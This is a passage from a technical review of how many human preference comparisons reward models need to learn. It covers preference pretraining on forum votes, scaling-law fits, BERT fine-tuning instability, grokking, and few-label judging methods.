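Label noise probably does not explain the difference between the tasks, because the hired labellers agreed with the researchers less often on sentiment than on summaries. The number of labels needed also depends on the standard of success. In a simulated sentiment task with error-free labels, a smaller model needed 20,000 to 60,000 labels to do nearly as well as direct training on the true reward, which is a stricter test than pleasing human judges. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that style needed so few labels partly because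 language models can learn to recognise sentiment from very few labelled examples.

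## Pretraining and model size

If earlier training explains why the style tasks needed so few labels, it may also reduce the number of comparisons that reward models need for other tasks. A standard reward model starts as a pretrained language model with an untrained head. In preference pretraining, developers first train the whole model, including the head, on large amounts of cheap preference data, then fine-tune it on the small dataset they care about.

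### Forum votes as preference data

Askell and colleagues tested this approach at Anthropic in 2021. They built 5.8 million comparisons from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, 1.1 million from Reddit and 1.4 million from Wikipedia. They scored each Stack Exchange answer as log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded, plus one point if the asker had accepted it, and labeled the higher-scoring answer as better. An accepted answer with seven upvotes, for example, scored 4, while an answer with no votes scored 0. On Reddit, they labeled the comment with more upvotes as better. The Wikipedia pairs came from edits that undid suspected vandalism, and they labeled the restored text as better.

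The researchers then split each comparison in two, a step they call binarisation. If answer A had beaten answer B, the new pairs were:

- "GOOD: A" beats "BAD: A"
- "BAD: B" beats "GOOD: B"

Each new pair contains the same answer twice with different labels in front, so the model never compares A with B. Write q(A) for the score of "GOOD: A" minus the score of "BAD: A". The pairwise logistic loss on the two new pairs then adds up to

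−ln σ(q(A)) − ln σ(−q(B)),

which is the loss for classifying A as good and B as bad, each on its own.

After pretraining, Askell and colleagues fine-tuned models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters on seven smaller tasks. One used the summary comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues, one asked for the most sensible continuation of a described event, and five were about ethical judgements. With 500 fine-tuning comparisons, preference pretraining clearly raised average accuracy for models above about 1 billion parameters, but smaller models did not seem to benefit. The large models still gained with 5,000 comparisons, but by less.

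Binarised pretraining beat pretraining on the original comparisons by about 5 percentage points at 500 comparisons and 2 points at 5,000. Askell and colleagues suggest that the original comparisons teach the model a detailed ranking, which it has to unlearn if the new task ranks answers differently. To test this, they put 676 artificial symbols in a random order, pretrained models on versions of that order with 10 to 640 random swaps, then fine-tuned them on the correct order. Models needed more fine-tuning examples as the number of swaps increased, and with enough swaps, pretraining was worse than no pretraining. A model that had learned only which symbols belonged in the top half did about as well as one pretrained on a moderately scrambled order.

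Binarisation should therefore help less than a forum ranking that matches the experts' preferences and more than one that contradicts them. Noise in the votes may be another reason binarisation worked. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, a loss that evaluated each answer separately also worked better with unreliable labels than the standard loss.

Preference pretraining with the preference loss alone helped at the smallest dataset sizes but did worse than no preference pretraining as the datasets grew. Adding an ordinary language-modelling loss on the better text in each pair made it help at all the sizes tested. The researchers suspected that the preference loss alone favours trivial features, such as length. In a separate test on Reddit data, they replaced the losing comment in each pair with text from a language model. This worked better for the two tasks that contained machine-written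 text, which is what most reward models have to judge.

A gain at 500 comparisons means the pretrained models were above chance there, but it doesn't show whether the other models were. The averages are also hard to compare with chance, because three of the ethics datasets count a group of statements as correct only if the model gets every one right. If a group has four statements, guessing succeeds 6% of the time, so 30% accuracy would be well above chance.

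Too little training may also explain part of the gain. With batches of 32, one pass over 500 comparisons takes only 16 steps, and the learning rate was 1% of the language-model pretraining rate. A new head may learn little in 16 small steps, even if the 500 comparisons contain enough information to train it.

### Fifteen million comparisons

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) took preference pretraining much further. They first compared forums by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 comparisons from each. The model trained on Stack Exchange scored 84% on RewardBench, compared with 77% for Reddit and 69% for Quora. Training on Stack Exchange's mathematics board alone gave 83%, so most of what the model learned about good answers carried over to other subjects.

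The researchers then trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million Stack Exchange comparisons. Training loss fell steadily, apart from a sudden drop late in the 72-billion-parameter run. Results on the 12 test sets depended on the kind of judgement.

| Kind of test | What the model must do | Effect of more pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Reject well-written answers that are wrong, incomplete or off-topic | Loss fell at every model size |
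| Objective | Recognise correct answers in mathematics, code and factual questions | The 72-billion model improved on all tests, the 7-billion model on some and the 1.5-billion model on none |
| Subjective | Predict which answer people or GPT-4 preferred | Loss soon levelled off or rose |

Differences in style explain part of the subjective result. As pretraining continued, the models relied less on length and formatting, but the labels from Chatbot Arena users and GPT-4 partly reflected a preference for both. When the researchers adjusted for style, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on most of the subjective tests. More pretraining still didn't help, possibly because the preferences of forum users and the judges in these tests also differ in ways other than style.

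Length also dominated early learning. On held-out forum comparisons where the longer answer had won, accuracy reached 82% very early and stayed there. Where the shorter answer had won, accuracy started at 57% and rose slowly over millions of comparisons. Without preference pretraining, a reward model trained on a few hundred expert comparisons probably uses many of them to learn that longer answers tend to win. With preference pretraining, it can use more of them to learn what the experts know.

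To test this kind of benefit, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models with and without WorldPM on three datasets: HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 comparisons), UltraFeedback (about 100,000), and a collection from the RLHFlow project (about 800,000). The table shows the average gain from WorldPM over the 18 accuracy tests in their results.

| Fine-tuning comparisons | Average gain, 7-billion model | Average gain, 72-billion model |
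|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 2.6 points | 3.3 points |
| 100,000 | 1.2 points | 1.4 points |
| 800,000 | 1.3 points | 0.3 points |

The smallest dataset benefited most, although the three datasets also differ in who labelled them and how. The gains also varied by test. After fine-tuning on 7,000 comparisons, WorldPM raised the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy in recognising correct code on one test from 70.5% to 78.8%, but its accuracy in predicting the choices of Chatbot Arena users rose only from 64.8% to 66.7%. Forum pretraining may help more when experts judge whether an answer is right than when they judge its tone.

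These experiments don't show whether preference pretraining removes a threshold at 2,000 comparisons, because the models without WorldPM already averaged 76% and 78% accuracy with 7,000 comparisons.

### Pretraining without preference labels

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, also trained a reward model without votes. They split each passage of mathematical web text into a beginning and a continuation, and trained the model to score the true continuation above those of the other passages in the batch. A batch of 32 passages gives 32 × 31 = 992 comparisons without any labeling.

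After 11 million tokens of this text, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored up to 7.7 points higher on RewardBench 2 than with an untrained head. The gain was 16.1 points on mathematics and 5.4 on safety, which the training text did not cover. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they are the peak of each training run. On the original RewardBench, where guessing gets 50%, the team's models scored from 60% with 1 billion parameters to 74% with 7 billion.

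A reward model can therefore score well above chance before it is trained on any human comparisons. Instruction tuning may account for part of the 7-billion-parameter model's score, but the 1-billion-parameter model had not been instruction-tuned.

The wrong continuations had to be hard to reject for training to help much. When Fan and colleagues cut passages only at the ends of sentences, the gain on RewardBench 2 fell from 7.7 points to 0.8. They attribute the drop to how they kept sentences whole, which filled each batch with unrelated passages. Cutting anywhere put neighbouring stretches of the same text into a batch, so the model had to follow the argument closely to tell them apart. Penalising very large scores also mattered. Without the penalty, a model's best-of-n choices on school mathematics problems improved at small n, then became worse than random at larger n.

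*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses another source of labels that needs no human annotation. Its reward model reads a reference answer along with the answer to be scored. During pretraining, the model sees two answers from one language model and one from another, and learns to give a higher score to the pair from the same model. The researchers then fine-tuned it on human rankings so that answers more similar to a good reference in quality would score higher.

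Reward models without the pretraining were competitive at predicting human preferences but worse for reinforcement learning. Policies trained with 7-billion-parameter reward models averaged 63.2% on 20 benchmarks with the pretraining and 60.8% without it, up from 56.5% before reinforcement learning. Accuracy on held-out comparisons can therefore understate the benefit of the pretraining. The method needs a reference answer for every prompt, which a specialised team may already have if its experts write them in their normal work.

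### The rectified scaling law

Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, proposed a way to express how much of a task a language model already knows. They fine-tuned 30 models of up to 7 billion parameters to translate English into Chinese, summarise news and follow mixed instructions. The datasets ranged from 200 to 1.6 million examples. On logarithmic axes, the loss fell slowly at first, then more steeply along a nearly straight line. An ordinary power law can't bend that way, so they added a term to the denominator:

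L(D) = B / (D_l + D^β) + E.

Here D is the number of examples, E is the loss with unlimited data, B sets the scale and β sets how quickly examples help. The new term, D_l, is the pre-learned data size. While D^β is much smaller than D_l, adding examples barely changes the denominator, so the curve is nearly flat. The law's average fitting error was 0.007, compared with 0.036 for a power law with the same number of free parameters.

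Lin and colleagues proved that the curve on logarithmic axes stops getting steeper at

D* = (D_l² + B·D_l/E)^(1/(2β)).

Suppose, for illustration, that D_l = 100, B = 300, E = 1 and β = 0.5. Then D* = 10,000 + 30,000 = 40,000 examples.

| Examples | Loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 |
| 200 | 3.63 |
| 2,000 | 3.07 |
| 40,000 | 2.00 |
| 1,600,000 | 1.22 |

Doubling the data from 200 examples lowers the loss by less than 4%, while doubling it from 40,000 lowers it by 11%. The law adds D_l to D^β, so with β = 1/2, a D_l of 100 contributes as much as 100² = 10,000 examples. If D_l were 10 and B were 30, the loss would still start at 4, but the flat phase would end at 400 examples instead of 40,000.

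In this law, a long flat start suggests that the model already knows a good deal and a few more examples add little. However, even for text generation, Lin and colleagues found that stronger models left the flat phase earlier and that harder tasks prolonged it, which is the opposite of what one would expect if a long flat phase always meant more knowledge. One reason may be that D_l expresses the model's knowledge as an equivalent number of new examples, so when each example teaches little, even modest knowledge gives a large D_l. Lin and colleagues also noticed that almost all models left the flat phase once their loss fell below 2.2, whatever the task.

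The flat phase often came after a steep drop. On mixed instructions, the loss of OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, fell from 4.44 to 2.02 with the first 200 examples, then only to 1.92 by 3,200. The early drop probably came from learning the format of the task. A curve that starts at 200 examples leaves out this drop, so it can look flat even when the first 200 improved the model more than the next 3,000 did. However, Microsoft's Phi-2 got worse at translation with its first 200 examples.

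The law becomes misleading if one applies it to a reward model with a new head. A text generator uses its knowledge from the start, so its initial loss reflects what it knows. A new reward head starts near ln 2 whatever the language model knows. Setting L(0) = ln 2 in the formula gives B = D_l(ln 2 − E), and the law becomes

L(D) = E + (ln 2 − E) / (1 + D^β/D_l).

The loss is halfway from chance to its final value when D^β = D_l. For a given β, a larger D_l now means the reward model learns more slowly. It would therefore be backwards to read a large D_l, fitted to a reward model's flat curve, as a sign of prior knowledge.

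Lin and colleagues fitted the law only to text generation and left RLHF for future work. There seems to be no published test of it on reward models.

Preference pretraining gives a reward model something closer to a real pre-learned data size, because the head no longer points in a random direction. In the toy model with 4,096 features, if pretraining leaves the head with an overlap of 0.3 with the direction the new task needs, its accuracy is 60% before the first new comparison. A new head would need about 630 comparisons to reach 60%.

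### Do larger models need fewer comparisons?

For text generation, larger models can need far fewer examples. In Lin and colleagues' mixed-instruction results, the largest GPT-2 model had a loss of 3.31 after 200 examples. The smallest, with about a twelfth as many parameters, needed roughly 25,600 examples to match it. Most of the larger model's advantage existed before fine-tuning, when its loss was 3.93 and the smaller model's was 4.86. A reward model with a new head can't start with such an advantage.

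Model size also predicted final performance poorly. Across all 30 models, the correlation between size and performance after fine-tuning on the full dataset was −0.21 for mixed instructions, 0.36 for translation and −0.24 for summarisation. OPT-6.7B performed much better than the smaller OPT models with 200 examples, but slightly worse with 1.6 million.

A larger reward model usually starts with better features, but it also has more of them to weight. The better features have to make up for the extra comparisons this takes. In the models that Askell and colleagues used, the hidden state grew from 512 entries at 13 million parameters to 8,192 at 52 billion. If every entry mattered equally, as in the toy model, the smallest model would need about 80 comparisons to reach 60% accuracy, and the largest would need about 1,300.

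The two effects could partly cancel, which might help explain why Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies did not need substantially fewer comparisons. But it would be a coincidence if the effects cancelled at every size across a thousandfold range. The model sizes tested may explain more of the result. Most of that range, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, lies below the 1 billion at which Askell and colleagues began to see a benefit from preference pretraining, and Gao and colleagues did not report using any. Their result is therefore weak evidence about a 70-billion-parameter model that has already learned from millions of forum votes.

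Other experiments on size give mixed results, and most don't measure how many fewer comparisons a larger model needs. Aouad and colleagues fitted the same formula to proxies of three sizes, but a good fit at each size doesn't show which one improved soonest. Shen and colleagues found that adding data had much the same effect on the RewardBench scores of all their reward models, though their smallest subsets had thousands of examples.

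*RM-R1* (2025) notes that some reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters outperform versions with 20 or 27 billion from the same developers. Its own reward models, which write out their reasoning before they judge, gained more from training at 32 billion parameters than at 7 billion. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tested similar judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters by training policies against them. Each doubling of the judge's size raised the policy's rating by roughly 116 to 136 Elo points, which usually means winning about two comparisons in three. However, among judges that reasoned first, the one with 8 billion parameters did slightly better than the one with 14 billion.

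Held-out accuracy can also fail to show the benefit of a larger reward model. Dou and colleagues built two reward models, with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters, that predicted human preferences about equally well. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy averaged 56.3% on the benchmarks when trained with the larger reward model, compared with 52.7% when trained with the smaller one.

In the WorldPM results, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 7,000 comparisons averaged 75.8% without preference pretraining and 78.5% with it. A 72-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the same data without preference pretraining averaged 78.0%. Pretraining on forum votes therefore raised the average slightly more than a tenfold increase in size did, and the smaller model is much cheaper to run. A team with a few thousand comparisons would do well to look for a reward model that already has preference pretraining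 before paying for a larger one.

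## Whether longer training on the same few comparisons helps

If a reward model stays at chance on a small dataset because it has taken too few optimiser steps, a team could fix the problem cheaply by training on the same comparisons many times. Research on other networks suggests this might work. Some language models that seemed unable to learn from 1,000 examples succeeded when researchers trained them for longer, and some small networks began to generalise on arithmetic tasks only after thousands of passes over their training data.

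### Fine-tuning runs that stay at chance

The failures on 1,000 examples involved BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. To turn BERT into a classifier, people replace its output layer with a new, random one and fine-tune the whole network, much as they do for a reward model. On small datasets, runs that differed only in their random seed could perform very differently, and some did no better than always guessing the most common label. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) examined failed runs on RTE, a dataset of about 2,500 sentence pairs in which the model must judge whether one sentence follows from the other. The training loss stayed close to ln 2, so these networks had not memorised their data either.

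Mosbach and colleagues then tested whether small datasets caused the failed runs. They drew 1,000 examples from each of three larger datasets and trained BERT 25 times on each set. With the usual three passes, many more runs failed than on the full data. When they trained for as many steps as three passes over the full dataset would take, only one of the 75 runs failed. For the largest dataset, that meant about 314 passes over the same 1,000 examples. Accuracy was still lower than with the full data, so the extra steps did not make up for the missing examples.

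The main cause was oversized early steps. Adam, the optimiser, keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, and uses their ratio to set each step. Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, so the standard algorithm scales them up to correct for this. BERT's original training code left out this correction. Without it, the usual settings make the tenth step about 6.5 times too large and the hundredth about 3 times, and a run on a small dataset can end before the error fades. In *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) found that 48% of runs on RTE scored below 55% without the correction.

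Mosbach and colleagues recommend fine-tuning BERT with Adam's bias correction restored, a small learning rate and 20 passes over the training data. They kept the original BERT recipe's warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually over the first tenth of training. On RTE, their recipe raised average accuracy from 50.9% to 67.3%.

Zhang and colleagues also reset between one and six of BERT's top layers to random weights before fine-tuning, because they suspected these layers were too specialised for the model's original task. The effect was largest on 1,000 examples from MNLI, where the model chooses among three labels, so guessing gets about 33%. All the runs below used the corrected optimiser.

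| Training on 1,000 MNLI examples | All pretrained layers kept | Top layers reset |
|---|---|---|
| Three passes (96 steps) | 52.2% | 66.4% |
| Longer (between 200 and 3,200 steps) | 67.5% | 68.8% |

A team that stopped after three passes would have seriously underestimated how much a model can learn from 1,000 MNLI examples, but MNLI was an extreme case. On six other datasets cut to 1,000 examples, longer training gained between 1.2 and 3.4 points. Training on related data first could help more than training longer. On the full RTE dataset, longer training raised accuracy from 69.5% to 72.3%, while training on MNLI beforehand raised it to 81.8%. Preference pretraining works similarly.

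No published work seems to have tested these fixes on reward models trained on a few hundred comparisons. The closest test is the four-pass control by Gao and colleagues, which changed the number of steps but not the learning rate, warm-up or initialisation. If the earlier estimate of their learning rate is right, it was about a fifth of the one used for BERT, so their proxies' steps were more likely to be too small than too large, the opposite of the problem with BERT.

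Average losses could also hide a few successful runs. If a quarter of the proxies in the four-pass control had learned as much as those trained on 8,000 comparisons, and the rest had learned nothing, the average loss would have been about 0.684, the value Gao and colleagues reported.

### Repeated passes over preference data

Mosbach and colleagues could train BERT until its training loss was almost zero without lowering its accuracy on new examples. Reward models seem to tolerate repeated training less well. *Command A* (2025), a technical report from the AI company Cohere, describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" when its reward models made a second pass over the same data. Cohere therefore trained in two stages, first making a single pass over about 4 million lower-quality comparisons and then training on 350,000 better ones.

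Label noise is one likely reason for the difference. A reward model that fits every comparison also learns the mistaken ones and becomes too confident about pairs that people disagree about. As a remedy, *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) proposes updating the labels after each pass using the model's own predicted probabilities, so that a comparison unlike any other in the dataset has less influence on later passes.

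However, a second pass is not always harmful. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trained reward models with 44 million parameters for five passes of 359 steps each. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on the 7,000 comparisons in HelpSteer2 for at least two passes of only about 55 steps each, and kept the version with the lowest validation loss. A warning based on millions of comparisons may therefore not apply to a team with 500, whose reward model takes eight steps per pass with batches of 64. More passes carry little risk for such a team if it measures held-out accuracy after each one and keeps the best version.

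### Grokking on arithmetic tables

Training and held-out performance improved together once learning began in the BERT experiments, but in grokking they improve at very different times. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer with about 400,000 parameters to fill in tables of arithmetic. One table listed the results of division modulo 97, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 96. The network was trained on half of the table's 9,312 entries, with each number represented by an arbitrary symbol, so it had to discover how the numbers were related.

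The network memorised the training entries in fewer than 1,000 steps. For the first 100,000 steps it showed almost no ability to fill in the other entries, but by about a million steps it filled in nearly all of them correctly. With batches of 512, a million steps is roughly 110,000 passes over the training data. Power and colleagues chose the settings for this run to lengthen the delay. They turned off weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, although they had found that using it more than halved the amount of data needed compared with most other settings.

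The delay depended strongly on the amount of data. One task used a table of 14,400 entries that combined rearrangements of five objects. When the network trained on between 25% and 30% of the table, removing 1% of the table from the training data increased the median number of steps needed to generalise by 40% to 50%. Going from 30% to 25% would therefore make training five to eight times longer. With much more data, the delay disappeared and the network generalised as it fitted the training set. For one polynomial, however, the network never generalised within the allotted time, even with 95% of the table.

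### Why there might be a critical data size

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes this behaviour to competition between two mechanisms inside the network. One memorises the training examples, and the other computes the answer by a general rule. The network learns to memorise first because that is faster. Once it gets every training example right, it can lower its loss further only by becoming more confident, which usually takes larger weights. Weight decay penalises large weights, so training gradually favours whichever mechanism produces confident answers with smaller weights.

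A general rule needs weights of the same size however many examples it covers, while memorisation needs larger weights for each new example. Memorisation therefore needs smaller weights than the rule below a critical dataset size, and larger weights above it. Below the critical size, more training can't help, because training favours the solution with smaller weights and the network has already memorised the examples.

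Varma and colleagues tested this with one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. They isolated memorisation by training on random labels, and found that memorising a larger dataset took larger weights to reach a given confidence, while the general rule needed no such increase. They also took networks that had learned the rule and continued training them on only part of the data. Below a certain dataset size, accuracy on new examples fell sharply to almost zero, and changing the strength of the weight decay did not change that size.

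The two mechanisms can coexist near the critical size. The researchers trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, slightly above their estimate of the critical size, and at least six ended with middling accuracy. The range includes 2,000 only by coincidence, since the critical size depends on the task and addition modulo 113 is unrelated to judging answers.

Varma and colleagues also acknowledge that the theory doesn't fully explain why networks can grok without weight decay, as the one that learned division did. They suspect that gradient descent itself tends toward small weights, though less strongly than weight decay does.

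### How large a model must be to grok

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, studied the same competition by comparing how quickly networks generalise and memorise. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of the division table for each of several prime numbers, with ten random seeds per setting. For each size, they counted the passes over the data that the network needed to generalise, and the passes it needed to memorise an equally large dataset with random labels.

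The smallest networks that could learn the task generalised without delay, including some that had enough capacity to memorise the whole training set. Larger networks memorised faster, and consistent grokking began near the size at which memorising became faster than generalising. Across ten primes from 97 to 139, the predicted and observed sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, although grokking typically began about 32% below the predicted size.

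Fitted formulas for the two times also predicted that no network of any size would grok consistently on primes above about 168, where the training set has about 14,000 examples. Song and Ye found five exceptions, at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. The limit arose because larger primes came with more training data, which slowed memorisation. This agrees with other grokking research on critical data size, which, according to *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026), often finds that networks generalise sooner when they have more data than the minimum.

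Any reward model in use today has ample capacity to memorise a small dataset. Song and Ye estimated that their networks could store 0.785 bits per parameter. At that rate, storing the labels of 2,000 comparisons, which contain at most 2,000 bits, would take about 2,500 parameters. The smallest proxy that Gao and colleagues kept had 3 million, so if it failed to memorise 2,000 comparisons, the reason was too little training.

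### Grokking on film reviews

Arithmetic tables are very unlike human preferences, so it matters whether grokking occurs with ordinary text. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. They attribute grokking to large weights, which let a network fit its training data without generalising. On their account, a network that starts with very large weights memorises first and generalises only after the weights shrink.

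Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, used this method to train one-layer transformers from scratch to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. They multiplied the usual starting weights by ten and used a small weight decay. Accuracy on new reviews stayed near 50% for about 350,000 steps, long after the model had memorised its training reviews, and then jumped to 87%.

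Much of this delay probably came from the starting weights. With the study's learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 0.01, weight decay alone shrinks the weights by one part in 100,000 per step. Undoing a tenfold increase then takes

ln 10 × 100,000 ≈ 230,000 steps,

which is most of the observed wait. A reward model that starts from a pretrained language model has no such excess to remove.

Zhu, Fu and colleagues define the critical data size as the smallest dataset with which the network reaches a chosen accuracy. Any learning curve that rises far enough has such a point, even if it has no sudden change. On IMDB, networks with less data than the critical size still reached about 67%, well above chance. On Yelp reviews, training on a tenth of the 352,000 reviews lowered accuracy by only about 5%. The researchers describe the transition as smoother in language than in arithmetic.

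The critical size grew as the researchers increased the network's width from 16 to 256, with wider networks needing a larger share of the IMDB reviews to reach 80%. Larger networks usually have the advantage, and the researchers suggest that the reversal may be due to their simplified training, which had little to prevent overfitting. The threshold that Gao and colleagues reported did not grow with network size.

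### Does grokking describe reward models?

Grokking starts with a network that gets its training examples right and new ones wrong, and this order of events does not fit a reward model that makes a single pass over its data. In a single pass, the training loss on each batch is measured before the model has trained on those comparisons, so it is effectively a held-out loss. If that loss stays flat, the model has not learned anything general, but it may still have memorised the comparisons. To find out, a researcher would have to score the same comparisons again after training.

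Four passes are also very few by the standards of grokking, and weight decay would have little effect in that time. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a fairly strong weight decay of 0.1, 125 steps would shrink the weights by about 0.01%. The four-pass control therefore provides almost no evidence about whether reward models could grok after 10,000 passes.

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 1 billion parameters on 25 random subsets of each of two preference datasets. Each comparison was in 20 subsets and missing from five, so they could measure memorisation as the average probability that the reward model gave to the chosen answer when it had trained on the comparison, minus the average when it had not. If these averages were 0.9 and 0.5, memorisation would be 0.4.

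Most comparisons had high probabilities in both cases, and few were strongly memorised. The models also relied on simple cues, such as length and whether an answer complied with the request, and applied them too broadly to new pairs. Varma and colleagues expect a sharp transition only if there is nothing for a model to learn between memorising and a general rule. A cue like length falls between the two, because it is quick to learn and works on many new pairs. However, the two datasets held about 58,000 and 137,000 pairs, and Verhoeven and colleagues measured the models after training, so their results don't show what happens first with 500 pairs.

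Grokking is more plausible where an expert's judgement depends on a combination of facts that the language model does not already represent. For example, a doctor might prefer whichever summary gives a dose suited to both the patient's weight and kidney function. A reward model could memorise the doctor's choice in each case long before it learned this rule. But if the better summaries were also clearer or more complete, the model would probably score above chance on new comparisons even before it learned the rule.

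### A sudden drop within a single pass

Reward models can also improve abruptly without repeated data. When Wang and colleagues trained their 72-billion-parameter WorldPM model on forum votes, the training loss suddenly dropped after about 12.6 million comparisons, or around step 1,260 of 1,500 with batches of 10,000. The gradient spiked at the same moment and quickly settled. The researchers call this a "moment of epiphany" and suggest that the model had found a more general way to represent preferences.

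This was not grokking, because the model never saw a comparison twice. It also has little to do with a threshold for small datasets, since the model had already trained on about 6,300 times the 2,000 comparisons at issue.

The drop in training loss is weak evidence of any kind of phase change. It happened once, in one run of one model. A change in the mix of comparisons could lower the loss without the model having learned anything new, and a few unusual batches could cause a gradient spike. If the model had become better at judging answers, its performance elsewhere should have jumped too. When the researchers used versions of WorldPM to choose among 256 answers, results on the Arena Hard benchmark stopped improving at about 10 million comparisons, before the drop. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, the 72-billion-parameter model did best after 600,000.

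Repeating the run with the comparisons in a different order would be a much better test. If the drop moved with particular batches, the data caused it. If the drop came at a similar point each time, and scores on held-out tests jumped with it, Wang and colleagues' explanation would be far more convincing.

### Telling the explanations apart

When a reward model trained on a small dataset performs at chance, the most useful measurement is its accuracy on the training comparisons after many passes over them. The table shows the result expected under each explanation.

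| Measurement | Too little training | Grokking | Too little data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | Low until the steps or settings change | High early on | High early on |
| Held-out accuracy with more passes | Rises along with training accuracy | Rises long after training accuracy | Stays near chance |
| Effect of a better learning rate | Large and quick | Changes the length of the delay | Small |
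| Effect of new comparisons at the same number of steps | Small | Shortens the delay | Large |

The four-pass control suggests that too little training is not the whole explanation. But the validation losses and gold scores that Gao and colleagues reported for it don't show whether the proxies had memorised the 2,000 comparisons. If the proxies had not, the test ended too early to distinguish grokking from a lack of data.

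Training a linear head on frozen features is another check. Its loss has no local minima where training can get stuck, so enough steps will always bring it close to the best fit. If the linear head beats chance on 500 comparisons and a fully fine-tuned reward model does not, the data contain enough information and the problem is the fine-tuning. If both stay at chance, the result is less clear, because the reward may not be a weighted sum of the features.

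Grokking and a lack of data are the hardest to separate because they look identical until the delay ends, and no finite run can prove that a model would never generalise. Varma and colleagues' experiment, which removed data from a trained network, suggests a test that avoids the wait. A researcher could train a proxy on 90,000 gold-labelled comparisons, then continue training it, with weight decay, on subsets of 500 to 8,000. If reward models have a critical data size like the one found in arithmetic, held-out accuracy should collapse when the subset is smaller than a particular size, and that size should stay the same when the weight decay changes. A gradual decline would point to an ordinary shortage of data.

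The simpler tests take little compute, since a hundred passes over 2,000 comparisons process 200,000 pairs, little more than twice the number in one pass over the 90,000 that Gao and colleagues used. Repeating this with several learning rates and random seeds, and recording training and held-out accuracy for each run, would show whether too little training caused the flat start.

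## Methods that learn from tens to a few thousand comparisons

A standard reward model replaces the language model's output layer, which lets it give a verdict in words, with an untrained head. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 keep the output layer or get more use out of a small set of labels. Some perform well above chance with far fewer than 2,000 labels. But a good language model can also judge answers without any labels from the team, so the effect of the labels is only clear when compared with that baseline.

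### Judging from written criteria

The simplest judge is a language model with a prompt that describes good answers. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, built one from Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion parameters, and used it to label all their data. The judge reads a prompt, a single answer and a rubric, then rates the answer from 1 to 5. It does this once each for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following.

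Instead of using the rating itself, the researchers took the probability p_k that the judge gave to each digit k and calculated

score = p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅.

If the judge gives an answer a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, the answer's average rating is 4.6, which separates it from other answers whose most likely rating is also 5. Using these averages instead of the most probable digit raised the judge's score on RewardBench 2 from 69.8% to 74.4% without any labels. Guessing gets about 25% on most of the benchmark's questions.

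Written reasoning had mixed effects. Qwen3-235B agreed with a large dataset's existing labels 76.7% of the time when it rated answers immediately, but 73.5% when it reasoned first, because after reasoning it usually put all its probability on one digit. More reasoning helped on JudgeBench, which tests difficult questions of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) lists OpenAI's o3-mini at 74.8% on its low reasoning setting and 86.2% on its high one, compared with 59.8% for the older GPT-4o. Current models are considerably stronger than these, so a team starting now would probably have a better baseline.

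"No labels" means none from the team. Companies usually train such models on large amounts of preference data before releasing them.

### Steering a fixed model with up to 130 labels

*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) describes a method that uses a few labels without changing any of a language model's weights. The method works on attention heads, the parts of the model that carry information from one place in a text to another.

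1. For each labelled example, the researchers ask the model whether an answer meets a criterion and record the output of every attention head at the end of the question.
2. They average each head's output across the examples.
3. They search for a set of heads to modify. Over 600 steps of trial and error, an algorithm raises the odds of choosing heads that lead to correct verdicts on labelled examples.
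4. To score a new answer, they ask the question again, replace the outputs of the chosen heads with the averages, and take the probability of "Yes" as the reward.

The table shows the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on the original RewardBench, where guessing gets 50%.

| Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (prompted to pick the better answer) | 72.0% |
| 12 | 76.1% |
| 20 | 76.7% |
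| 40 | 76.0% |
| 80 | 76.9% |
| 130 | 77.2% |

These label counts appear to apply to each of the benchmark's four categories, so the total may be up to four times as high. Even so, a dozen labels per category produced most of the gain, and the later differences are small enough to be noise. The unmodified model already had 22 of the 27 points above chance. Ordinary fine-tuning on 130 labels reached 73.6%, and GPT-4o reached 87.6% with no labels.

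How the model was asked affected its accuracy more than the labels did. When the researchers scored answers one at a time by the probability of "Yes", without steering, accuracy was 50.1%, even though the model could tell good answers from bad ones when it saw both. Similarly, a reward model with a new head can be at chance because its score does not reflect an ability the model already has.

The paper suggests that a few labels work best for well-defined tasks such as safety, because a handful of examples can show what is unsafe but can't cover all of mathematics. Its RewardBench results offer little support for this, since accuracy rose by 2 points on safety for each of the two language models tested, but by 8 and 16 points on reasoning.

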